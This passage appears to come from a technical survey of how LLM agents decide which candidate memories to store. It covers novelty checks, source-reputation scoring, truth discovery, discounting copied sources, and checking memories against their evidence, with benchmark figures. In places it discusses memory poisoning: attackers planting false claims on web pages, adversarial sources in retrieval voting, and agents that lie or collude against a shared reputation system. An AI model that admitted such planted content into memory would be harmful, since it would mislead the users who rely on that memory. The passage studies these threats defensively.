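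The order of the checks also matters, because a novelty check that runs first can reject a correction before it is compared with the memory it contradicts. A-MAC searches for a conflicting memory only if the candidate's overall score is high enough, and low novelty reduces that score. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar problem in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. They sent it 400 writes in conflicting pairs, and its near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of them before the contradiction detector could run. In the 90 pairs where both writes were accepted, the detector always marked the older one as outdated. The test text was repetitive and many of the rejected writes were exact duplicates, so it is unclear how many genuine corrections were lost.

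One remedy is to look for conflicts by structure instead of similarity. Yadav's commercial system, MemStrata, splits each fact into subject, relation and value, such as user / lives in / Denver. If the store has a different value for the same subject and relation, the new fact replaces the old one, which moves to a history. In four tests with 20 to 30 changed facts each, a model that had to answer was right 93–100% of the time with this rule, and 63–85% when ordinary retrieval gave it both versions. The test sentences were simple templates. On messier sentences, the share of facts the system split correctly dropped from about 97% to 44%.

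*MEMOIR* (2026) requires more evidence than similarity alone. It retires an old fact only if the new one has a similarity to it of at least 0.85, a separate detector finds signs of a contradiction, and at least two of three language-model judgments agree that the new fact replaces the old.

Even a gate that recognizes corrections can make mistakes when an old value returns. If the agent sees Boston, then Denver, then Boston again, the user may have moved back, or the agent may have reread an old email. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, points out that no fixed rule that uses only the values and their order can be right in both cases. On 130 changes taken from software projects, MemStrata answered 98.5% of questions correctly, but only 10.8% after the old statements appeared a second time. A rule against restoring retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it also ignores real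 reversals. To distinguish the two cases, the gate needs provenance, here a record of whether the last "Boston" describes a new event or comes from an old document.

### False statements that look new

Checking for novelty can limit duplication and resource use, but it doesn't measure whether a statement is true. If an extractor invents "User is allergic to peanuts" and the store has nothing about allergies, the candidate will look highly novel, while a correct statement that the user has made before will look redundant. Zahn and Chana combine novelty with other signals and give source reputation the most weight, because they found that a statement's source was the best predictor of its quality.

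The novelty signal can keep an earlier error in the store. If the store contains "User is allergic to peanuts" and the user later says "I'm not allergic to peanuts", the gate may drop the remark as a repetition because the two sentences are so similar. Actual repetitions can also be informative. When a second source independently confirms a stored fact, the gate should add that source to the existing memory instead of storing the text again, because the agreement is a reason to trust the fact more.

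## Source reputation and agreement between sources

The support a second source's agreement adds to a stored fact depends on how reliable the sources are and whether one copied the other, so an admission gate needs to estimate both reliability and copying.

A source is whatever a candidate memory came from: the user, a tool such as a database, a web page, another agent, or a note the agent wrote in an earlier session. These sources can be wrong for different reasons. Users generally know where they live but may misremember when a museum opens. A database can be out of date, and an attacker can plant false statements on a web page. The facts in the agent's own notes usually came from somewhere else. If the agent read on a forum that a service allows 100 requests a minute and wrote that down, the source is still the forum.

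### Fixed ratings and running records

The simplest method gives each kind of source a fixed rating. Zahn and Chana sort sources into quality tiers by features available to the gate before anyone checks the claim, such as peer review and institutional backing. *MAP-Graph* (2026), which describes a memory shared by several agents, also lowers trust as information passes along a chain. It scores a memory by multiplying the lowest rating among the recorded sources by other factors, one of which falls by 0.10 for a summary and by 0.08 for a message from another agent. If the record names no source, the rating defaults to 0.80, so a memory of unknown origin can get a higher source rating than one from a known source rated 0.70.

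A running record can respond when a source turns out to be wrong. The usual method counts the source's right claims *r* and wrong claims *w*, and adds 1 to each count:

$$\text{estimated reliability}=\frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. A new source starts at 0.5. A source with 8 right claims and 2 wrong ones has an estimate of 9/12 = 0.75, and another wrong claim lowers it to 9/13 = 0.69. With 80 right and 20 wrong, one more wrong claim would lower the estimate only from 0.794 to 0.786.

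Most agents will check too few claims from any one source to build a useful record. In September 2026, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, proposed that agents pool their experience. In their system, Cairn, an agent looks up the reputation of a website, tool or other agent before using it, and afterward submits a rating from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the source's "right" count and 0.2 to its "wrong" count. Evidence loses half its weight every three days. Cairn then pulls the mean μ toward 0.5 when there is little evidence:

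$$\text{score}=c\mu+(1-c)\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad c=\frac{n}{n+3}$$

Here *n* is the amount of evidence left after the decay. If an unrated source gets a single rating of 0, then μ is 1/3 and *c* is 1/4, so the score drops only from 0.5 to 0.458. One malicious or mistaken rating therefore does little damage. The three-day half-life makes sense for online services, which break and get repaired, but it would suit a source of facts less well, because a newspaper's record would keep only about a thousandth of its weight after a month.

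Chard and colleagues simulated agents that lied, colluded or rated everyone else 0. The scores stayed accurate while most raters were honest. As the share of agents giving zeros approached half, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents as unreliable.

When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified the liars with an F1 of 1.00. When agents refused to deal with anyone who had a low score, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody was collecting the evidence that would have confirmed who was lying. A memory gate that rejects everything from low-rated sources may likewise miss evidence that a source has improved or that its first rating was unfair. Checking a small sample of the rejected candidates would help.

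### Estimating facts and sources together

A running record requires someone to check which claims were right, but truth discovery needs much less checking. It estimates the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together, giving a claim more weight when reliable sources make it and rating a source as more reliable when its claims are probably true. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied this method at Google to 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web.

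The basic model assumes that a question has one right answer and *n* wrong ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the right answer with probability *A*, and each wrong answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Each source therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by

$$\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

The method starts with a guess at each source's accuracy and uses these guesses to compute the probability of each answer. It then updates each source's estimated accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

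Suppose sites X and Y list a company's location as Boston, and site Z lists it as Denver. X gives the founding year as 1998, Z gives 2001, and Y gives no year. With ten possible wrong answers and a starting accuracy of 0.8, each site multiplies the odds of its answer by 40. Boston then has a probability of 0.97, while 1998 and 2001 each have a probability of 0.45.

| | Starting accuracy | Accuracy after one round | Weight in the second round |
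|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 0.80 | 0.71 | 24 |
| Site Y | 0.80 | 0.97 | 327 |
| Site Z | 0.80 | 0.24 | 3 |

In the second round, the probability of 1998 rises to 0.67 and that of 2001 falls to 0.08. The two years are no longer tied because Y agreed with X about the headquarters, although nobody has checked either year.

A wrong fact can also come from the program that read the page. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages. Four give Barack Obama's nationality as the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". Their full model estimates the quality of the extractors separately from that of the pages, so it can attribute many of the Kenya readings to bad extraction. Agent memory needs the same distinction, because if a language model invents a fact while summarizing a conversation, a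 simple running record would count the error against the user.

Researchers checked 100 websites that had scored above 0.9 for accuracy and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, which measures prominence from the links between pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Chard and colleagues found a similarly weak link between popularity and quality on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated nearly 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents, and the correlation between an agent's average rating and its upvotes was 0.03. The ratings covered qualities such as reasoning and good faith and didn't measure truth directly, but the result doesn't support using popularity as a measure of reputation.

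Reliability estimates help most when bad sources are common. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) compared majority voting with voting weighted by estimated reliability. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, majority voting was 74.4% accurate and weighted voting 73.8% with one adversarial source. With seven, majority voting fell to 31.2% and weighted voting to 55.2%. Weights based on the sources' true reliability would have given 55.5%, so errors in the estimates lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

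If most sources repeat the same error, truth discovery may rate them as accurate and the correct source as unreliable. Starting from some facts already known to be true reduces this risk. Truth discovery also needs several sources that answer the same questions. A gate will rarely have these for personal facts, since the user may be the only source for something like a penicillin allergy.

### Reliability depends on the subject

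A single rating for a source can mislead even if the counts behind it are correct. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about movies. Suppose a site like this has been right on 45 of 50 claims about drugs and 2 of 10 about movies. Its combined rating of 47 out of 60, or 78%, would greatly overstate its accuracy about movies.

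| Record | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| All claims | 48/62 = 0.77 |
| Drugs | 46/52 = 0.88 |
| Movies | 3/12 = 0.25 |

A gate that uses the overall rating would accept the site's claims about movies at a threshold of 0.7 and reject those about drugs at a threshold of 0.8.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a registry that grades each source separately on each subject. It follows the example of hadith scholars, who graded each person in the chain that had passed down a report about the Prophet Muhammad. The difficulty is that each separate grade rests on fewer claims. Dong and colleagues had the same problem with individual web pages, 74% of which yielded fewer than five facts, so they pooled sparse pages from the same website. A gate could similarly use a source's overall grade until there are enough claims from that source on a subject.

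Language models already limit their trust by subject to some extent. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models the records of two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated explanations of other events in the village. When the explanation was natural, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, five of the six models rated it 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 if the better forecaster endorsed it. When it involved spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Part of this gap may exist because the models found spirits too implausible for any endorsement to help much. In a version set in a world where spirits exist, the gap disappeared for only one of the five models. The models may still misjudge which subjects a good record applies to, since success at forecasting river levels is only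 weak evidence that someone knows what causes fevers.

### How well language models judge sources

Instead of counting, a developer could ask a language model how far to trust a source. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, and asked again. A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more for a more reliable outlet. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings, and 0.07 with the outlet's popularity.

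The models were better at rating outlets than at using the ratings. When a prompt told them to rate the outlet first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published ones. Larger and newer models did no better at weighing sources, although the newest one tested was GPT-5, from 2025. It would therefore be safer to get a rating for each source in advance, correct it where records exist, and have the program apply it than to rely on the model to weigh the source properly each time.

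A source label can strongly affect which of two texts a model chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning and different source labels. The models sensibly chose papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when recommending medical papers, but only 19% of the time when recommending computer vision papers. Other preferences depended on how the label was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. A model might therefore favor an impostor with a convincing name over the real organization under an unfamiliar handle. With real news stories, telling the models not to favor any source did little to change their choices.

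Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources to remove the influence of familiar brands. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The models generally favored information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. These preferences were much clearer than those in Learn2Discern, perhaps because the models had little other basis for judging invented facts.

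Repetition could reverse the models' preference for the government over social media accounts. When the same social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favored its answer over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two different accounts with identical tables produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single table carried the names of both accounts, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's answer. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second source. Instructing them to ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government.

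*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) suggests that agents follow confident wording in a stored memory more than the memory's stated source. An admission gate should therefore count the sources itself before it stores a claim.

### Combining independent sources

For claims that need high confidence, Zahn and Chana combine several independent paths to the same claim:

$$C=1-\prod_i(1-c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence that path *i* provides. With three independent paths at 0.9, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the combined confidence is 0.999. If the second and third sources copied the first, there is only one path, and the confidence is still 0.9.

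Strictly, the formula gives the probability that at least one path is right, which can be higher than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and all three happen to say yes. The formula gives 0.875, although their agreement is worthless. If yes and no were equally likely at the outset, and *k* independent sources with accuracy *p* agree, Bayes' rule gives

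$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

For three sources at 0.9, this gives 0.9986, almost the same as the simpler formula. For two sources at 0.7, it gives 0.845, while the simpler formula gives 0.91. The simpler formula is a reasonable shortcut for very reliable sources, but it gives too high a value for mediocre ones on yes-or-no questions. It also doesn't account for sources that disagree.

Neither formula helps if the gate can't distinguish copies from independent reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, in general, the reports alone aren't enough to distinguish them. When two sources with accuracy 0.7 both say yes, the correct probability of yes is 0.845 if they are independent and 0.700 if one copied the other. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

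Bara also measured how much damage copies do. A small language model read memos about a fictional company and estimated its revenue. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and computed a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.0% of cases with one reading of one memo, but in only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo, because the range became much narrower while the memo's own error remained. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true figure in 92.7% of cases.

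Rereading a document can still help a little, because it averages out some of the reader's mistakes. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ, then *m* reports are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. The readings shared the memo's error, and the model also tended to repeat its own misreadings. Together, Bara's estimates of these two effects put ρ at about 0.81, so the 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Asking the same model to check a document again and again therefore adds very little.

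Comparing embeddings, as novelty gates do, doesn't solve the problem of counting sources either. Bara grouped reports by similarity and treated each group as one source. Changing how the reports presented their information altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the actual number of sources altered it by 0.04.

The gate needs provenance instead. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each record back to its original sources and counts two records as independent only if both have acceptable original sources and share none of them. Under this rule, a forum post, the agent's note about it and a report based on the note count as one source. A claim of unknown origin can't corroborate anything, so the rule can discard real evidence. According to *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), treating a relayed claim as a new observation counts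 the evidence twice, while treating a new observation as a relayed claim discards evidence. Even a complete provenance record can miss a shared source, such as a press release that two articles rely on but don't mention.

### GovMem: a gate that discounts copies

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a system that collects similar observations from several agents into one candidate memory. It then groups the observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that they don't count as independent evidence. After looking for counterevidence and checking where the claim applies, GovMem stores the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person. The main measure is false promotion, defined here as the share of automatically stored memories that should not have been stored.

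The first test used synthetic records containing claims that were copied, outdated, planted by an adversary or valid only in other circumstances. A gate that stored claims according to how often they appeared had a false promotion rate of 59.7%, and one that counted distinct sources had a rate of 62.5%. GovMem reduced the rate to 4.0% while storing 96% of the valid claims, and sent 15.1% of candidates to review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this test around the signals GovMem reads. The test shows that discounting copies works when the gate has good information about copying.

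The second test used 120 candidates from the researchers' own project, drawn from 79 recorded agent runs and some project reports. People labeled 67 of the candidates as safe to store. The published rates correspond to the following counts:

| Policy | Safe, stored | Unsafe, stored | Sent to review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 67 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 | 10 |
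| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 65 | 7 | 45 | 3 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 | 6 |
| Review everything not independent | 59 | 2 | 59 | 0 |

GovMem reduced false promotion to 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for checking sources and scope. It did this largely by sending 69% of the candidates to a person, and it automatically stored fewer than half of the safe ones. The 3.2% is one error among 31 stored memories. On the 35 held-out candidates, the rate was 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 37.5%.

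The last policy in the table is much simpler. It sends every candidate without independent support to a person, and checks the sources and scope of the rest. Its false promotion rate was 3.3%, almost the same as GovMem's, but it stored nearly twice as many safe memories and needed 24 fewer reviews. Most of the safety in this test therefore seems to come from detecting evidence that isn't independent and having a person review it. GovMem's other steps did not make the stored memories noticeably safer, though they may still be useful for producing an audit record.

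The results were much worse outside the project. Qi and colleagues took candidates from public records of two programming agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and selected 133 for close review. These included 72 that GovMem's policy would have stored and 11 that had passed a stricter check for signs of verification. Reviewers judged none of the 133 safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the stricter check, and marked 19 as needing further review.

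In those 11 cases, the apparent verification was usually routine output from a testing program, a warning, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. A test can pass without checking the statement the agent wants to remember. GovMem's low error rate on its own project did not carry over to these cases. However, the researchers had chosen difficult and suspicious cases, so the result doesn't mean that programming agents never produce memories worth storing.

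Two reviewers labeled all 133 candidates separately before settling their differences. They agreed on 78, or 58.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and the reviewers never both chose to store the same candidate. The finding that none was safe to store is therefore firmer than the 114–19 split between rejection and further review. The reviewers agreed only 56.4% of the time on how the evidence was connected, for example whether it was independent, copied or produced by a shared tool. Both GovMem and the simpler rule need that judgment to decide which candidates a person should see.

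## Checking a fact against the record it came from

Counting independent sources helps only if each of them contains the claim. A language model can change the meaning when it condenses a conversation into a short statement, so a gate can run a support check, which compares the candidate with the conversation, document or tool output it came from.

### Shared words, different meaning

The check that needs the least compute measures word overlap, the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the source. For its confidence signal, A-MAC uses an overlap score called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

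Overlap can be high even when the meaning has changed. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a speaker who had been doing engine swaps and suspension modifications on a car and was now "learning about body modifications". A language model wrote a memory of this in which the speaker transforms the car "with engine swaps, suspension modifications, and body modifications". Every content word in the quoted phrase appears in the source, in the same order, but the memory records the body modifications as work on the car when the speaker was still learning about them.

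In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes get through. They took 60 correct values that a model had extracted from a benchmark of long conversations and made 179 false ones from them by inserting a negation, reordering the words or substituting words from outside the source.

| Check | False values admitted (of 179) | Correct values rejected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
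| At least 60% word overlap | 179 | 0 |
| At least 95% word overlap | 64 | 0 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen) | 72 | 3 |
| MemTxn's ordered rule | 0 | 0 |

MemTxn requires the extractor to cite a passage that occurs in the source, and the content words of the new value must all appear in that passage in the same order. Suppose a user writes "I take the train, not the bus" and the extractor produces "the bus, not the train". All the content words appear in the passage, but in a different order, so MemTxn rejects the value.

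The perfect score depends heavily on which false values the test used. None were made by leaving words out of the passage, which the rule allows, so "allergic to penicillin" would pass against "I'm not allergic to penicillin". The list of car modifications would also pass, since its content words are all in order. The rule would reject "vegetarian" for a user who wrote "I don't eat meat", because the word isn't in the source.

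MemTxn also makes admissions reversible. It keeps the old version of a fact when it activates a new one, and it saves a snapshot for restoring the store after a fault. In the hardest tests, with 16 damaged records among 64, it restored the full store in all 272 runs.

### Asking a model whether the source supports the memory

Entailment is a better standard of support than shared words. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. "I moved from Boston to Denver in May" entails "User has lived in Boston", contradicts "User has never left Boston", and neither entails nor contradicts "User found a job in Denver". Only the entailed statement should pass a support check.

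In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a language model rate the source's support for the candidate five times, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The gate admits the candidate if the mean rating is at least 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.68, so the gate would reject that candidate.

They tested the gate on three sets of facts, half of them with planted errors. A typical error changed one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the published rates correspond to these counts:

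| Test | Correct facts admitted | Planted errors admitted | Errors among admitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

The synthetic test was easy because it used five short, unambiguous source texts, and some of the errors were added clauses that openly contradicted the fact. On the Multi-Session Chat conversations, the gate admitted more than half of the errors. A stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on LoCoMo, admitting 34 of the 50 correct facts and 8 of the 50 errors.

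Zhang and Li attribute the wrong rejections on LoCoMo to facts that the conversation only implied or spread over many turns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gate looked for support in a store where they had already put the correct facts. The search may have failed to find them. Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for memories drawn from documents and tool outputs.

Repeating the rating helps little. On the synthetic texts, going from one rating to ten lowered the share of errors from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen and made no difference with Llama 3.3 70B. This fits Bara's finding that a model tends to repeat its own misreadings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered Qwen's share of errors more, from 5.5% to 1.2%.

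A gate can also compare a candidate with the store instead of the source. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, retrieve the stored facts most similar to a new one and have a language model look for contradictions. When there is a contradiction, their system updates the old fact, rejects the new one or flags both for a person. It detected 66% of 50 false facts the researchers had inserted into clinical guidelines on high blood pressure, while the next best system detected 14%. But this method can't replace a check against the source, because an invented allergy won't contradict anything if the store has no facts about allergies.

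### Testing the extraction step

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores extraction, updating and answering separately, whereas LoCoMo scores only final answers. The benchmark contains long synthetic conversations between an assistant and each of 20 users, with a reference list of the facts that a system should store after each session.

For extraction, recall measures how many of the reference facts the system stored. To measure accuracy, GPT-4o splits each stored memory into its smallest factual claims and checks each claim against the dialogue and the reference list. A memory gets full marks if these sources support every claim, half marks if they support only some, and none otherwise.

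HaluMem also includes 2,648 distractors, false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In one conversation, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, but the user replies that the friends were Linda and Joseph. A system that stores Mark as a supportive friend has stored the assistant's mistake.

None of the systems tested in 2025 reached 62% accuracy. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained a small model to decide whether to store a fact, search for context, wait for more information or ignore the input. The model did far better on recall and accuracy.

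| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% |
| MemReader-4B | 96.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% |

Kang and colleagues mark the distractor measure as one where lower is better, but Chen and colleagues define it as the share of distractors that a system ignores, so higher is better. If both teams calculated it in the same way, MemReader stored about four in five of the assistant's false statements. It could still score 92% for accuracy because the judge accepts claims that appear in the dialogue, including the distractors. A support check for facts about the user should therefore depend on who made the statement, and should not treat the assistant's unconfirmed remarks as evidence.

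Better extraction didn't lead to better answers here either. MemReader answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and MemOS 67.2%, though the two tests used different answering models.

Developers can also use support checks in training. In *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a second language model grades each update on whether it captures the important new information, preserves valid old memories and adds only what the evidence supports. The memory model then learns to prefer updates with higher grades. Without the reward from these grades, its average score on held-out tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7. The training discourages errors like one made by another system, MemAgent, which read a list of sample commands that included "add new email to contacts" and stored a memory that the user had added a new email.

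### Splitting a memory into claims

A judge that reads a whole memory at once may overlook one wrong detail, so it helps to check each claim separately. But splitting a memory into claims can lose the connections between them. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" contains two claims, that the user moved to Boston and that the user has a new job. Both may be true even if the user moved for some other reason.

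Liu and Zhao prove that no later step can repair this loss. If two memories differ only in the word "because" and the splitting step drops it, the verifier (the model that does the checking) receives the same input for both and must give them the same score. Liu and Zhao therefore break a memory into "obligations", which include its relations and qualifications as well as its simple claims. In the Boston memory, the claim that the job caused the move is a separate obligation.

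They used 512 constructed memories to compare six ways of checking. "Caught" is the share of unsupported relations that the verifier detected, and "kept" is the share of valid memories supported by several passages that it accepted.

| What the verifier checks | Qwen: caught | Qwen: kept | Gemma: caught | Gemma: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole memory | 60.8% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Each simple claim | 16.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 100% |
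| Questions about who did what | 39.2% | 56.4% | 97.5% | 20.5% |
| The memory rewritten as claims and links | 59.5% | 94.9% | n/a | 0% |
| The whole memory, with its claims listed | 58.2% | 87.2% | 82.3% | 97.4% |
| Each obligation separately | 29.1% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |

Checking simple claims was the worst way to catch false relations with both models. Otherwise, the best method depended on the model. The rewritten version worked well with Qwen, but Gemma rejected every valid memory that needed several passages. With Qwen, checking each obligation separately used 2.2 times as many tokens as checking the whole memory and caught half as many errors.

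The wording of the prompt may matter more than the method. In a separate test with Qwen, three methods scored between 12.8 and 37.6 with the default prompts. After Liu and Zhao tried nine prompts for each method, the scores rose to between 46.2 and 48.1.

### An audit of 400 real memories

Constructed errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones language models make on their own. Liu and Zhao (September 2026) used their DerivAudit framework to audit 400 unaltered model-written memories, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem. Two model instances judged whether the evidence supported each obligation, and a third settled disagreements without knowing which instance had given which judgment. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

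Each memory came with citations to the passages it was based on. Several systems rely on such links. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that saves the source evidence first and checks proposed memories against it before storing them. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes another, in which every claim must keep a link to the exact words that support it.

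The citations were a poor guide to whether a memory was valid. They gave too little support for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. Liu and Zhao then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. These supplied the missing support for about 60% of the poorly supported memories, so a gate that checked only the citations could have rejected many valid memories. About 17% of all the LoCoMo memories and 21% of all the HaluMem ones still lacked support, though the search may have missed support for a few of them.

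More context can also expose an error. One memory stated that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months, and its citations seemed to support this. The wider conversation showed that the four months referred to the piano.

Liu and Zhao then used three models as the gate on the 391 memories with a settled label, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. "Rescued" memories are the valid ones that their citations alone did not sufficiently support.

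| Verifier | What it checks | Unsupported admitted | Supported admitted | Rescued admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| | Broader history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| | Broader history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| | Broader history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| | Broader history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
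| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| | Broader history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| | Broader history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

With broader history, all three models admitted more of the rescued memories, but Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported ones. Even with the list of obligations, the models admitted 59–89% of the unsupported memories. Without a gate, 19.9% of the stored memories would be unsupported. The best gate in the table, Gemma with obligations, would reduce that to about 13.5% but lose 19 valid memories. With Llama, the share would still be about 18.4%.

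### Why scattered evidence makes false combinations harder to reject

In one HaluMem memory, a user called Sharon Brown is "actively building" a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversation, she aspires to establish the academy but hasn't started building it. The conversation elsewhere describes her network as supportive, but nothing connects that support to the academy.

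A verifier has to combine facts from different passages to accept valid memories, but this also leads it to accept connections that nobody stated. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. They tested it with 70 sets of matched examples that varied whether the relevant facts appeared together or apart. When the facts were apart, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false combinations by judging the whole memory and 11.4% by using the list of obligations.

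Long or distant context doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant text of the same length in the same positions, Qwen's acceptance of false combinations fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, depending on the method. When they removed all the evidence for a valid memory, Qwen usually switched to rejecting it. Qwen could therefore detect missing facts, but it often failed to detect a missing link between facts that were present.

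### More checks can mean more wrong rejections

A longer checklist can lead a verifier to reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took memories that the evidence supported and had the verifier check extra details that they already knew to be true, without changing the memories or the evidence.

| Verifier | Valid memories admitted, no extra details | With four extra details |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.1% |
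| Gemma | 93.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | 35.5% |

With two extra details, Gemma's rate had already fallen to 12.1%. Qwen's confidence also fell, but usually not far enough to change its decision. Liu and Zhao attribute the decline to noise that accumulates as a model makes more checks.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The extra details came from other memories of the same conversation, and the passages shown to the verifier may not have covered all of them. If so, the verifier was correct not to confirm those details. Either way, a gate should check only the claims in the candidate memory, and developers should test it on both valid and false memories.

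### The harm from distorted and missing memories

Liu and Zhao measured the harm from each kind of mistake by giving a model the correct memory, a distorted version of it, or no memory, while keeping everything else in its context the same.

| Model answering | Extra failures with a distorted memory | Extra failures with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.0 points | 99.5 points |
| Qwen | 83.8 points | 92.8 points |
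| Llama | 92.2 points | 94.9 points |

The figures are high because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on that one memory. The figures measure the harm when an agent needs the memory, and most requests will not need it.

A distorted memory may also do more damage than a missing one. Models qualified for the test only if they could usually recognize when a memory was absent. When a memory is missing, the agent would therefore often answer that it doesn't know, and the user could supply the fact again. A distorted memory is more likely to produce a wrong answer that the user has no reason to question.

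### Supported but false

A support check can't catch an error in the source itself. A gate would admit a user's mistaken remark that a museum opens at nine, just as it would admit the agent's false report of a flight booking. Zhang and Li warn that people may mistake memories that pass their gate for verified facts. They also note that a model may approve a plausible but wrong claim if knowledge from outside the source is needed to judge it.

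One of the benchmarks used by Cui and colleagues counts the latest statement as correct, and MemTxn beat ordinary retrieval on it by 17 to 24 points of F1 with five models. In one case, an earlier memory gives the citizenship of the French film director Cédric Klapisch as France, and a later one gives it as Malaysia. MemTxn shows the model only the later value, and the false answer "Malaysia" gets full marks.

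A gate can avoid some of these errors by storing who made the claim. "User said the museum opens at nine" is supported and true, and it remains so as long as later rewriting keeps the attribution. An agent planning a visit would still need to check the museum's website. For the user's own tastes and plans, what the user has said is usually the best evidence available, so a support check is much more useful there.

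## Admitting lessons by how well they worked

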